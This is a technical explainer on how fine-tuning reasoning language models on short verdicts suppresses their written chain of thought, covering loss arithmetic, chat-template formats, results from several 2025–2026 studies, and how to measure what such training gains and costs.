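# Restoring step-by-step reasoning in a language model fine-tuned only on short verdicts

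## Fine-tuning on verdicts alone, and what can be lost

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it gives a final answer. Most current reasoning models write these steps in a reasoning block, which is marked off by special tags and usually hidden in chat interfaces. Organisations often train such a model further on their own data, which mostly contains no reasoning. Verdict-only fine-tuning is further training on inputs paired with a short final answer, such as "safe", "intervene" or a billing code. Afterwards, the model often gives a direct answer, which is a verdict with no written reasoning before it.

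Li and Debnath (2026), in *Preserving the trace*, describe a typical starting point. A customer arrives with 10,000 labelled examples and wants to specialise a reasoning model on them. Each record holds, say, a support ticket and the intent under which an agent filed it. The agent had some reason for choosing "card payment fee charged" over "transaction fee charged", but no step in the workflow asked for it, so nobody wrote it down. Clinical notes with their billing codes have the same gap, and so do contract clauses with their risk ratings. Li and Debnath fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Thinking, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on about 7,800 banking queries of this kind. Its valid reasoning rate, the share of responses with a complete, non-empty reasoning block, fell from 100% to zero. (The rate says nothing about the quality of what stands in the block.)

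### Why people train on bare verdicts

People mostly fine-tune on verdicts alone because verdicts are the data they have. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) point out in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* that organisations pick small models for their speed and low cost, then customise them with modest datasets, many of which contain no reasoning. A stronger "teacher" model could write the missing steps, but that requires extra generation and may be impractical when the data is private or specialised.

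The training also works, at least on the task itself. In *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding*, Lenz, Ortiz Rosario and colleagues (2025) turned public German medical catalogues into 518,116 question-answer pairs. A typical question asks for the diagnosis code of a given tumour description, and the answer is the code. They fine-tuned eight open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and tested them on real diagnosis texts from their hospital, the University Medical Center Mainz. Accuracy on one of the coding systems, ICD-10-GM, rose from 1.4–24% to 41–58%, and malformed codes almost vanished. They kept the answers short because short answers are faster to generate and easier to process. Li and Debnath saw a similar gain on the banking queries, from 69.3% to 93.3% for the Qwen model, as long as the list of intents stayed fixed. The model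 could not have worked out by reasoning how one particular bank files its tickets, so it had to learn that from the records.

Reasoning takes a lot of compute and may add little to a classification task. *TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) compared seven prompting strategies on ten models and five text classification datasets. Simple step-by-step reasoning typically improved performance by 1% to 3% on the larger models, while many strategies used 10 to 100 times as many tokens. In the Mainz study, the built-in reasoning mode of the Qwen3 models was over 100 times slower than fine-tuned direct answering and generally less accurate.

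Reasoning does harm in some settings. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to label text as safe or unsafe. Reasoning raised overall accuracy, but when they allowed the classifier to flag only 1% of harmless texts, it caught 40.0% of the unsafe ones without reasoning and 13.8% with it. Reasoning pushed the model's confidence towards the extremes, so it was as confident in its mistakes as in its correct verdicts, and a stricter threshold could not separate them. In its documentation on tuning Gemini models, Google Cloud advises customers to set the thinking budget to off or its lowest value for tuned tasks because, it says, the tuned model "omits the thinking process".

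So verdict-only fine-tuning is often a sensible choice. It is a poor choice when the task needs intermediate steps. Li and Debnath trained the same Qwen model on 900 grade-school mathematics problems with bare numerical answers, and its accuracy on held-out problems from the same collection dropped from 96.5% to 34.5%. It is also a poor choice when someone intends to read the reasoning, such as a reviewer who has to approve a decision. Li and Debnath treat accuracy and auditability as separate motives for restoring reasoning, because the best remedy for one may work badly for the other.

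### Fine-tuning, and the means of getting reasoning back

Supervised fine-tuning shows the model thousands of inputs, each paired with a target response, and adjusts the model's weights to make those targets more probable. If every target is a bare label, the model becomes more likely to answer with a bare label. *Putting on the Thinking Hats* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a survey of training on written reasoning, describes such training as learning "how to think" rather than "what to answer".

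Many of these experiments keep the original weights fixed and train an adapter, usually LoRA, which is a small set of added weights. Removing the adapter therefore restores the untuned model, including its reasoning. The difficulty is keeping both the reasoning and the newly learned task.

Several methods change only the text around the model. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator places ahead of the conversation. Chain-of-thought prompting adds a request such as "Think step by step", in the system prompt or beside the question. Few-shot demonstrations are solved cases placed in the prompt for the model to imitate; to bring reasoning back, they would show the steps as well as the verdict. (Google Cloud lists getting rid of such examples, to shorten the prompt, among the reasons for fine-tuning in the first place.)

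Prefilling is more forceful. The operator writes the first words of the model's response, and the model continues from there, as Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* explains. For a reasoning model, the natural prefill is the tag that opens the reasoning block. Anyone who runs an open model can do this, but not every hosted service allows it. Claude models from version 4.6 on do not support prefilling, according to Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026).

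Some models can answer with or without a reasoning block from the same weights. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how the Qwen team trained its flagship models on a mixture of both kinds of response, with flags in the user's message to choose between them. Users can also set the mode through the chat template, the script that wraps each message in the markers the model expects. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that when users turn thinking off this way, the template prefills the response with an empty reasoning block. The model has learned to answer straight after that block.

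A model can write its reasoning in the answer text even when its thinking block is empty or missing, so a check that only looks for tags can miss it. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with its thinking mode disabled, still wrote explicit inference in 99.9% of its responses to open-ended questions. Across the models tested, reasoning in the answer text was least common on yes/no questions and more common on multiple-choice ones. Verdict tasks resemble these closed formats, so models can answer them directly most easily.

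### Habit, ability and influence

"The model has stopped reasoning" can describe a loss of habit, ability or influence. Let *x* be the input, *z* the written reasoning and *y* the verdict. Guo and colleagues write direct answering as *x* → *y* and chain-of-thought answering as *x* → *z* → *y*. In chain-of-thought answering, the model generates each step from the input and the steps so far, *p*(*z*ᵢ | *x*, *z*₍<ᵢ₎), and then the verdict from the input and all the steps, *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*). Habit is the model's tendency to write *z* without being prompted to. Ability is how good *z* and *y* are once something makes it write *z*. Influence is how much *y* changes when *z* changes. The formula doesn't guarantee influence, since *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*) can be much the same whatever *z* contains.

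An invented case shows how they can differ. A shop refunds faulty goods returned within 30 days. A customer buys headphones on 3 March and returns them, faulty, 32 days later on 4 April, so the right verdict is "refuse". The shop has fine-tuned several models on its past decisions, in which most headphone cases ended in refusal.

A model that has lost only the habit prints "refuse" and stops. If the shop opens the reasoning block for it, the model counts 32 days and refuses; if someone changes the count to 22, it grants the refund. A model that has lost only the ability opens the block unasked, miscounts the days as 29 and grants the refund. Its verdict still follows from its steps, because it refuses once someone corrects the count. A model that has lost only the influence opens the block, counts 32 days and refuses. Its fault shows only when someone changes the count to 22 and it still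 refuses, because it was basing its verdict on the headphones. In this case, only the model without the ability gives the wrong verdict, though it is also the only one whose written reasoning accounts for its decision.

*Fine Until Fine-Tuned* (Sheikh, 2026) came close to isolating the habit. Sheikh took a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model that had just been trained on several thousand mathematics solutions, seen once each, and gave it twenty updates on everyday instructions at a high learning rate. These instructions were not bare verdicts, but training on them also rewarded answering without a reasoning block. Without prompting, the model no longer opened its reasoning block and solved at most about a third of the test problems. When the block was opened for it, it solved 94.7%. Sheikh calls the first figure free accuracy and the second forced accuracy.

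Twist and colleagues found a similar pattern without forcing anything. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on chemistry answers that included explanations but no reasoning block, then tested it on grade-school mathematics. It produced valid reasoning in 60% of its responses. Its answers were correct in 80% of all responses and in 98% of those with valid reasoning. This comparison is weaker evidence than Sheikh's, because the model may have kept reasoning on the problems it found easier.

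Loss of ability is harder to establish. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, trained Qwen3-8B on the bare decision whether an assistant should speak up in a group conversation or stay silent. They scored it by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages over the classes, so that the rare moments for speaking count as much as the common moments for silence. Training raised the score from 0.096 to 0.620 with thinking off, but lowered it from 0.536 to 0.367 with thinking on. The drop may not mean worse reasoning, because switching thinking on allows a reasoning block but doesn't ensure that the model writes anything in it. In *GRADE* (2026), a study of automatic scoring for AI tutors, turning thinking on after LoRA fine-tuning cut one score from 0.72 to 0.22, and the reasoning chain was empty.

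*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) gives a clearer sign that fine-tuning on labels alone can harm more than the habit of writing out reasoning. When four models trained this way were prompted to give a rationale before judging whether an image was persuasive, their balanced accuracy (the average of the per-class hit rates) dropped by 5.5 to 9.4 points.

Whether the reasoning influences the verdict matters most to anyone who wants to use that reasoning for oversight. Mendi and Bent argue that an explanation is useful for oversight only if it reflects the computation that produced the action. Reasoning that meets this condition is called faithful, while fluent reasoning that the verdict does not depend on is called decorative. An answer-conditioned rationale is written by a person or model that already knows the answer, so it cannot have shaped that answer, however sensible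 it sounds.

A model's reasoning can have little influence on its answer even before fine-tuning. Li and Debnath planted errors in the reasoning of the untuned Qwen model to test whether its answer would follow them. The answer followed the errors 45% of the time on competition mathematics but only 1% of the time on the banking queries, so fine-tuning had hardly any influence to remove on the banking task.

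### The order of work

The first step in repairing such a model is to measure the loss by running the untuned and fine-tuned models on the same cases and recording accuracy and valid reasoning rate for both. Without the untuned model's results, a weakness that existed before fine-tuning can be mistaken for damage. The cases should include tasks outside the training data, since the loss may be largest there.

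The next step is to ask the model to reason, using a system prompt or worked examples, because this only uses more tokens and leaves the weights unchanged. If the model still answers directly, the operator can make it reason by starting its response with the opening of a reasoning block. The difference between free and forced accuracy then gives an estimate of how much of the loss is habit. Neither step is sure to help. When Mendi and Bent tried prompting and prefilling on their model, which decides whether to speak or stay silent, its decisions got even worse and faithful reasoning did not return.

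Sheikh's results are a good reason to retrain a model briefly before concluding from a poor forced score that it has lost an ability. Another of his models had trained on a few hundred solutions about eight times each. After the same twenty updates on instructions, its forced accuracy was 59.3%. Appending the word "Wait" whenever it stopped early recovered only 41% of its loss relative to the model that saw each solution once. By the criterion he had set in advance, this counted as lost competence. Then five updates of reasoning training, using 160 examples, closed 98% of the gap. The reasoning had been suppressed, so that a prompt or a few training steps could restore it, rather than erased, in which case the model would have had to learn it again.

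Cutting, replacing or corrupting a model's reasoning can test whether the verdict depends on it, but only if there is reasoning to examine. Even recovered reasoning can lack substance. One of Li and Debnath's attempted repairs brought the valid reasoning rate on the banking queries to 99.4%, but in nearly every case the "reasoning" was just the label, which the model then repeated as its answer.

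Whether to train differently next time depends on what the reasoning was for. A support desk with a fixed list of intents and no reviewer who needs to see the reasoning can keep its direct classifier. The choice is harder if the desk expects to add intents later. On a test that included intents missing from its training data, the Qwen model fine-tuned only on verdicts scored 68.7%, compared with 72.0% for the model without fine-tuning.

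## How training on bare verdicts teaches a model to skip its reasoning

Li and Debnath's banking model lost all of its reasoning in a single pass over the data. The causes are the loss, which is the number that training is meant to reduce, and the way software formats each training example.

### The loss on one training row

Supervised fine-tuning works through a target response one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a special marker. At each position the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the loss grows as the probability of the correct next token shrinks. For an input *x* and a target response *s* of *T* tokens, the cross-entropy loss is

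*L* = −Σₜ₌₁ᵀ log *p*(*s*ₜ | *x*, *s*₍<ₜ₎)

*Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey by Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), gives this as the standard objective. The objective reaches zero only if the model gives every target token a probability of 1.

Li and Debnath show one of their banking rows as formatted for the Qwen model. The input is the customer's message. The target starts with an empty reasoning block, which consists of an opening tag, a blank line and a closing tag. Another blank line, the label "automatic_top_up" and an end-of-turn marker follow. The empty block accounts for three of the target's nine tokens. The chat template added this block, which was not in the original data.

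Because the loss is a sum over tokens, it splits into two parts. Let ∅ stand for the empty block and *y* for everything after it:

*L* = −log *p*(∅ | *x*) − log *p*(*y* | *x*, ∅)

The first part has nothing to do with banking. It shrinks as the model becomes more likely to open its reasoning block and close it immediately. The second part trains the model to give the right label straight after that empty block.

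Suppose, for example, that the untuned model gives an empty reasoning block a probability of 1 in 1,000 and, after that block, gives the right label a probability of 1 in 10. Using natural logarithms, the row's loss is 6.9 + 2.3 = 9.2. Three quarters of that comes from the empty block, so the quickest way to reduce the loss is to stop reasoning.

The empty block is also easier to learn than the labels, because its three tokens are the same in all of the roughly 7,800 rows, whereas the label depends on the message and can be any of 77 intents. One pass over the data therefore includes more than 23,000 tokens that train the model to leave the block empty.

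Raising the probability of one token lowers the probability of others. At each position, training raises the correct token's score in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is its current probability, and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's own probability. Just after the opening tag, an untuned reasoning model gives most of its probability to the first words of a chain of thought, so most of the reduction falls on those words. Li and Debnath therefore call the disappearance of reasoning the expected result of the training objective, not a side effect.

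### Templates with and without an empty block

Chat templates differ in how they format a training example that has no reasoning. Li and Debnath compared three templates. The one for Qwen3-4B-Thinking writes an empty reasoning block. The one for Google's Gemma-4-31B puts the label directly after the marker that opens the model's turn. The one for gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, writes a header that marks the final answer, then the label.

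Training on rows with no reasoning block, not even an empty one, can also make a model stop reasoning. The loss is then −log *p*(*y* | *x*), and the label (or, for gpt-oss, the final-answer header) stands where the model would normally have started to reason. Any probability it gains there comes largely from the tokens that would have opened the reasoning. In Li and Debnath's mathematics experiment, valid reasoning fell to zero in all three models. Accuracy on held-out problems fell from 90.5% to 67.0% for Gemma and from 90.5% to 31.7% for gpt-oss, while Qwen, as reported above, fell to 34.5%.

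In the Qwen3 models, the empty block already marked non-thinking mode before fine-tuning. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes training examples that pair this block with a "no think" flag. Some examples with reasoning had no flag, because thinking was the default. A verdict-only row has an empty block but no flag, so it teaches the model to skip its reasoning even without the flag, when the Qwen team had taught it to reason.

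This also explains why switching thinking back on may have no effect. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) confirms that the prompts for Qwen3's two modes differ only in the empty block and the whitespace after it. A model fine-tuned on such rows can write that block itself. Lenz and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to combine fine-tuning with thinking mode for medical coding. Their fine-tuned Qwen3 models no longer used the thinking process, so no comparison was possible.

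Some chat templates add the reasoning block's opening tag automatically. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* notes that models before Qwen3 had this tag built into every generation. With such a template, fine-tuning cannot stop the block from opening, but it can change what the model writes inside it.

Li and Debnath recommend printing one rendered training row, including its answer, before spending any money on training. This takes one line of code and shows whether the template adds an empty block. The check also matters for prevention, because one common remedy, recommended in SWIFT's fine-tuning guide *Qwen3 Best Practices*, is to leave that block out of the loss, which works only if the block is there. Printing a row can also reveal that a template has dropped reasoning from the data. The gpt-oss template reads reasoning from a different field than the other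 two, and Li and Debnath at first trained the model on rows whose reasoning had been dropped without warning.

### Four models trained on chemistry answers

Twist and colleagues tracked the loss of reasoning step by step in four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Qwen3-8B writes the whole reasoning block itself, while Olmo-3-7B continues from an opening tag that its template supplies. Llama-R1-8B is a Llama model trained mainly on reasoning written by the larger DeepSeek-R1. Nemotron-7B is NVIDIA's reasoning version of an older Qwen model.

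They trained a LoRA adapter for each model on 2,674 chemistry questions for three passes, or about 2,000 steps of four questions each. Every 100 steps they tested the model on 256 held-out chemistry questions, 256 problems from GSM8K (the grade-school mathematics collection that Li and Debnath also used) and 256 programming tasks from EvalPlus. The training data contained no mathematics or programming tasks, so these two tests show whether the damage spreads beyond chemistry. They used no system prompt and averaged each main result over two training runs.

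Besides the valid reasoning rate (VR), they recorded three ways in which a reasoning block can fail:

- The empty rate (ER) counts responses that have the tags with nothing between them.
- The missing rate (MR) counts responses in which the software finds no block at all.
- The truncated rate (TR) counts responses that begin a block and never properly finish it, either because they run out of room or because the model simply stops.

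These rates and VR add up to 100%. Pass@1 is accuracy on a single attempt, and Rpass@1 is the same measure for only the responses with valid reasoning. If VR falls while Rpass@1 stays about the same, the model reasons less often but still does well when it reasons. Twist and colleagues treat this pattern as a sign of what they call reasoning-trace collapse. If both fall, the remaining reasoning has also become less reliable.

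On chemistry, the share of responses with valid reasoning fell from 73% to 0% for both Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B. Accuracy rose from 29% for Qwen and 34% for Nemotron to between 50% and 57%, so judged by accuracy alone, the training would have looked successful. Part of the gain came from the models finishing their responses. Before training, 27% of each model's chemistry responses broke off inside the reasoning block and scored zero. Qwen's accuracy on the responses it did complete was already 40%.

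Qwen3-8B stopped reasoning early in training. Its VR on chemistry had fallen to about 10% by step 400, after some 1,600 questions, and reached zero by step 700 in both runs, with nearly two thirds of the training still to come. This fits the argument from the loss that the model learns an empty block quickly because it is the same in every row, while chemistry takes longer to learn.

The GSM8K results reported above, 60% valid reasoning and 80% accuracy, are from this same Qwen model, which had scored 95% before training. Of the remaining responses, 22% had empty reasoning and 18% were truncated. Truncated responses have no usable answer, so the figures imply that the model was right about 93% of the time when it left the reasoning block empty. Almost all of the lost accuracy came from truncated reasoning.

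The model was 98% accurate on the problems where it still reasoned, but this may partly reflect which problems those were. One run supports this suspicion. Over its last five tests, the model gave both valid reasoning and a correct answer on largely the same problems. Of the 152 such problems at the end, about 147 had already met both conditions at step 1,600.

Several smaller checks, with one run each, gave similar results. Qwen3-14B lost its valid reasoning on chemistry, as the smaller model did. With lower learning rates, the model kept its reasoning for longer but learned less chemistry. When Twist and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics instead, valid reasoning disappeared on GSM8K and collapsed on chemistry, but much more of it survived on programming. After training on code, the damage was clearest on code. The loss tends to be worst on tasks close to the training task, but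 it can also occur on tasks that weren't part of the training.

### Why the default format is not a safe choice

Twist and colleagues trained each model twice, once on rows with an empty block and once on rows with no block. The default is an empty block for Qwen3-8B and no block for the other three models. The table gives the results at the end of training, in per cent, alongside those of the untuned models. Scores near the middle of the range have a margin of error of about 7 points either way.

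| Model | Training rows | Chemistry VR | Chemistry accuracy | GSM8K VR | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K Rpass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | untuned | 73.0 | 28.9 | 98.4 | 95.3 | 96.8 |
| | empty block (default) | 0.0 | 54.1 | 60.2 | 79.5 | 98.4 |
| | no block | 0.0 | 52.3 | 96.3 | 96.3 | 97.2 |
| Olmo-3-7B | untuned | 83.6 | 23.8 | 99.6 | 96.5 | 96.9 |
| | empty block | 61.5 | 22.9 | 79.7 | 74.8 | 93.9 |
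| | no block (default) | 59.2 | 19.9 | 44.9 | 41.4 | 92.2 |
| Llama-R1-8B | untuned | 57.4 | 32.4 | 93.8 | 85.9 | 89.2 |
| | empty block | 70.9 | 43.2 | 100.0 | 70.1 | 70.1 |
| | no block (default) | 0.2 | 54.5 | 58.6 | 69.9 | 76.0 |
| Nemotron-7B | untuned | 73.0 | 34.0 | 100.0 | 94.5 | 94.5 |
| | empty block | 0.0 | 51.4 | 99.8 | 93.0 | 93.2 |
| | no block (default) | 0.0 | 53.5 | 99.4 | 92.4 | 92.5 |

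For three of the four models, the default template was worse for preserving reasoning on GSM8K, and for Nemotron it made no difference. The models' makers designed the default to present conversations consistently. A layout can be correct for that purpose, but training the model to reproduce it can still teach the wrong habit.

A plausible explanation for Qwen's result is that the Qwen team had already used the empty block as a general switch for turning reasoning off, including in mathematics. Training the model to produce the block on chemistry questions may therefore carry over easily to other subjects. A row with no block is an unfamiliar layout for Qwen3, so the effect of training on such rows may stay closer to chemistry. Twist and colleagues did not test this explanation.

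Olmo failed differently. It almost never left its reasoning block empty on GSM8K, but after training on rows with no block, it failed to finish the block in 55% of its responses. It rarely ran out of room. In the run that Twist and colleagues examined, only 0.4% of responses reached the length limit, and the model otherwise stopped before closing the block. Since Olmo's template opens the block for it, the model may have learned from its training rows to write an answer and end its turn, and then done so while still inside the block. Training on rows with an empty block, which at least contain a closing tag, cut the share of unfinished responses on GSM8K to 20%. On chemistry, most of Olmo's unfinished responses did run out of room, so no single explanation covers both tests.

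Llama's results show why a format should not be chosen by valid reasoning rate (VR) alone. Training on rows with an empty block preserved valid reasoning in every GSM8K response, compared with 59% for rows with no block. Accuracy was 70% in both cases, down from 86% before fine-tuning. The reasoning that survived had become less reliable, which VR does not measure. The model trained with the empty block also scored lower on chemistry, 43% against 55%, so preserving its reasoning may have kept it from learning some of what the fine-tuning was meant to teach.

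No format was best for all four models. With a new model, it makes sense to try both formats on a small scale and record the one used along with the learning rate and the data. The effect of the format also depends on whether the empty block counts in the loss. In a second experiment, Twist and colleagues kept the empty block in the training rows but excluded it from the loss, and Qwen3-8B retained most of its reasoning on chemistry.

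### Losing the block and losing the explanation

The chemistry targets put an explanation before the answer, outside the reasoning block, so they were not bare verdicts. Training on them taught the models to write their reasons in the answer text. A VR of zero therefore does not mean that the models had stopped writing out reasons.

The loss shows the difference. If *e* is the explanation, a chemistry row with an empty block has three parts:

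*L* = −log *p*(∅ | *x*) − log *p*(*e* | *x*, ∅) − log *p*(*y* | *x*, ∅, *e*)

The first part discourages reasoning in the block, but the second trains the model to write an explanation, and the third lets the answer draw on it. A bare verdict has no explanation. Its answer text starts with the label, which also discourages reasoning there before answering, and the end-of-turn marker comes right after the label, which discourages explaining the verdict afterwards.

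A model can write out its reasoning on open-ended questions but often skip it on multiple-choice and yes/no questions. When Lei and colleagues tested untuned models with thinking switched off, Qwen3-4B wrote explicit inference in nearly all of its responses to open-ended questions, but in only 49.3% on multiple-choice questions and 1.3% on yes/no questions.

This may help explain why Twist and colleagues' Qwen model did so well on GSM8K with its block empty. It could still do its arithmetic in the answer text. Li and Debnath's Qwen model was trained on bare numbers, so it could not do arithmetic there either, and its accuracy fell much further. The comparison is loose, because the models differ in size and only Li and Debnath trained theirs on mathematics. The 93% also covers only selected problems, which may be the easier ones.

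In *TLRD*, Liang, Tan and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence on bare labels. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3-12B to predict outcomes from tables of data, using only the labels as targets. When asked for explanations, the models often returned malformed text or just repeated the label, and the explanations they did give were shallow. On a task of inferring a person's line of work from a dating profile, Gemma's macro-F1 was 58.7 when it gave only the label and 49.0 when it also had to explain, slightly below its 50.3 before fine-tuning. In one case it classed someone as a student because the profile mentioned a master's programme, and dismissed the other features as less important. Liang and colleagues don't count how often the explanations failed, so it is hard to say how far the models lost the ability to explain their answers.

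The amount of training matters too. *CLSGen* (2026) tracked a model's writing while training it only to classify, and found that its ability to generate text had almost disappeared after the eleventh pass over the data. Li and Debnath used only one pass, and Twist and colleagues used three. The result suggests that prolonged training on classification can damage a model's general ability to write as well as its habit of explaining.

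After lighter training, a model can resume writing more than a verdict, but the extra text may be unhelpful. In *GRADE*, Bhalerao, Chang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B to judge a tutor's replies in mathematics lessons as "yes", "no" or "to some extent". With thinking switched on and 1,024 tokens available for reasoning, the model left its reasoning block empty and wrote free-form solutions to the mathematics problems instead of judging the tutor. Before fine-tuning, the same settings had produced unreadable verdicts only 1% to 2% of the time.

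## Measuring what the fine-tuning gained and cost

Verdict-only fine-tuning changes a model's weights and usually also stops it from reasoning before it answers. To separate the two effects, the operator needs to score both the untuned and the fine-tuned model on the same cases, once with direct answers and once with reasoning.

| | Direct answers | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | *D*₀ | *R*₀ |
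| Fine-tuned model | *D*₁ | *R*₁ |

The gain is *D*₁ − max(*D*₀, *R*₀). The baseline is the better of the two earlier scores because the operator could have had that score without any training. The damage is *R*₀ − *R*₁, the drop in the model's score when it reasons. Comparing *D*₁ only with *D*₀ exaggerates the gain if the untuned model depended on its reasoning. The gap between *R*₁ and *D*₁ doesn't measure the damage, because it can open when only the direct answers have improved.

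The operator should collect these four scores on each of three tests. Held-out cases from the trained task show whether the training worked. A shifted version of the task, with new categories, different wording or harder problems, shows whether the learning carries over. An unrelated task shows whether the damage has spread, as it did from chemistry to mathematics in Twist and colleagues' models.

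Each reasoning score should be reported with its valid-reasoning rate, because if the reasoning block is empty, *R*₁ is a second direct score taken with an unfamiliar prompt.

The token limit must also be high enough for the model to finish its response. A limit of 2,048 tokens cut off the reasoning of Li and Debnath's untuned Qwen model, which scored about 74% on GSM8K, and they briefly concluded that it was mediocre at grade-school mathematics. With a higher limit, it scored 96.5%. Under the old limit, fine-tuning would have appeared to lower the score by 40 points instead of 62. Li and Debnath then raised the limit for each model and task until fewer than 2% of responses reached it.

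### Speaking up or staying silent

Mendi and Bent report all four scores for their task of deciding when to speak up in a group conversation. The roughly 16,000 conversations are synthetic, and each has a gap that an assistant could fill, such as a factual error, an undefined concept or a missing source. The conversations contain 173,325 decision points, and speaking is right at about 13% of them.

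In both modes, the prompt calls for a single token, "<" to speak or ">" to stay silent. The modes differ only in whether Qwen3's thinking switch is on. In reasoning mode, only the decision after the reasoning block counts. Mendi and Bent trained a LoRA adapter for Qwen3-8B on the decision token alone, in two passes over the data, and tested the model on 400 cases. Below, the interruption rate is the share of silent moments at which the model spoke, and the miss rate is the share of opportunities to speak at which it stayed silent.

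| Qwen3-8B | Mode | Macro-F1 | Interruption rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | direct | 0.096 | 98.9% | 2.6% |
| Untuned | reasoning | 0.536 | 23.2% | 57.9% |
| Fine-tuned | direct | 0.620 | 27.6% | 7.9% |
| Fine-tuned | reasoning | 0.367 | 62.4% | 23.7% |

Without reasoning, the untuned model spoke almost every time, so nobody would have deployed it in that mode. Fine-tuning raised the score without reasoning by 0.524, to 0.620. But the untuned model had already scored 0.536 with reasoning, so the gain over the better earlier option is 0.084. Fine-tuning also lowered the score with reasoning by 0.169.

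The miss rates are all multiples of 1/38, so the test set contained only about 38 true opportunities, and the interruption rates fit the other 362 cases. These counts reproduce all four macro-F1 scores. The untuned model with reasoning caught 16 opportunities and interrupted needlessly 84 times, while the fine-tuned model answering directly caught 35 and interrupted needlessly 100 times. The 0.084 gain in macro-F1 therefore corresponds to 19 more opportunities caught and 16 more needless interruptions.

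With reasoning, the fine-tuned model caught 29 opportunities, compared with 16 for the untuned model, but it also interrupted needlessly 226 times, up from 84. Balanced accuracy with reasoning hardly changed, at 59% for the untuned model and 57% for the fine-tuned one. The fine-tuned model reached 82% when it answered directly. Fine-tuning seems to have made the model much more likely to interrupt when it reasons, and perhaps only slightly worse at distinguishing moments that call for an interruption from those that don't.

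A measure that does not depend on the threshold for speaking, such as AUROC, would help to settle this. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen opportunity above a randomly chosen silent moment. Mendi and Bent report an AUROC of 0.637 for the untuned model with reasoning, but no figure for the fine-tuned classifier in either mode.

Which model is better also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose a missed opportunity does as much harm as *k* needless interruptions. The fine-tuned model's direct answers are then better than the untuned model's reasoning if 19*k* > 16, or *k* is above about 0.8. The fine-tuned model's reasoning mode is better only if *k* is above about 11, because it interrupted 142 more times to catch 13 more opportunities. A *k* that high might be reasonable for a clinical assistant that watches for dangerous mistakes, but hardly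 for one that listens to meetings.

Macro-F1 can also give a useless policy a respectable score. An assistant that never spoke would score 0.475 on these 400 cases, more than the fine-tuned model scored with reasoning. When Mendi and Bent tested GPT-4o without fine-tuning, its direct answers missed every opportunity and still scored 0.462. It makes sense to include a constant answer, such as never speaking, among the baselines whenever one class is rare.

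There are so few opportunities that each one changes the miss rate by 2.6 points. The 95% range is roughly 42% to 72% for the untuned model's miss rate with reasoning and 3% to 21% for the fine-tuned model's direct miss rate, so chance is unlikely to explain the drop in misses. The gain of 0.084 is less certain because Mendi and Bent give no margin of error for it and report only one result for the fine-tuned classifier. When they repeated a reinforcement learning experiment with different random seeds, results varied more between seeds than between training objectives. A test set with 400 opportunities would reduce the margin of error on a miss rate to 5 points or less.

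Mendi and Bent repeated the comparison on Qwen3-30B, a larger model from the same family. After training, its score rose from 0.104 to 0.713 when answering directly and from 0.494 to 0.562 with reasoning. They treat this as a replication because the fine-tuned model again did worse with reasoning than without it. However, only the gap between the modes replicated, since the reasoning score rose by 0.068 instead of falling. That increase may be noise, because this test used only 200 cases, which would contain about 19 opportunities at the same rate. The evidence that this kind of training harms the reasoning mode on this task therefore comes from Qwen3-8B alone.

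### New labels and harder problems

Mendi and Bent tested their classifiers only on the task they had trained them for. Li and Debnath also tested on shifted versions of their task. They both work for Crusoe, a cloud company, which published their study and ends it by inviting readers to become customers. Crusoe sells the computing that some of the remedies require, so finding a large loss in performance from verdict-only training suits its business. But the study recommends verdict-only training, the cheapest option, for classification with fixed labels.

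They gave all three of their models the same training settings. They tested the versions trained on GSM8K on three sets of problems: 200 held-out GSM8K problems; SVAMP, a set of short arithmetic problems with altered wording; and MATH-500, a set of competition problems. For the banking queries, they trained one version on all 77 intents and another on 60, then tested the second with the other 17 added. They did the same with AG News, a set of news articles sorted into four topics, where they left out either technology or world news. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after verdict-only training.

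| Test | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Gemma-4-31B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 96.5 → 34.5 | 90.5 → 67.0 | 90.5 → 31.7 |
| SVAMP | 93.5 → 63.3 | 92.5 → 89.0 | 92.5 → 74.3 |
| MATH-500 | 78.3 → 24.4 | 84.3 → 34.4 | 77.7 → 19.2 |
| Banking, fixed labels | 69.3 → 93.3 | 83.7 → 93.7 | 82.7 → 95.3 |
| Banking, unseen labels | 72.0 → 68.7 | 80.7 → 80.8 | 84.7 → 83.2 |
| AG News, fixed labels | 86.3 → 92.3 | 88.3 → 90.7 | 86.0 → 91.0 |
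| AG News, technology unseen | 65.0 → 42.0 | 65.3 → 38.0 | 55.0 → 45.0 |
| AG News, world news unseen | 89.0 → 84.3 | 92.3 → 87.0 | 90.0 → 86.7 |

In mathematics, all three models lost the fewest points on SVAMP, probably because its short problems need fewer steps. Gemma lost only 3.5 points there but 50 on MATH-500. Someone who tested it only on easy arithmetic would conclude that fine-tuning had barely affected its mathematical ability.

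On the banking queries, Qwen's small drop with unseen labels is uncertain because its score after training varied by about 2.4 points between runs. However, the gain seen with fixed labels clearly disappeared in all three models.

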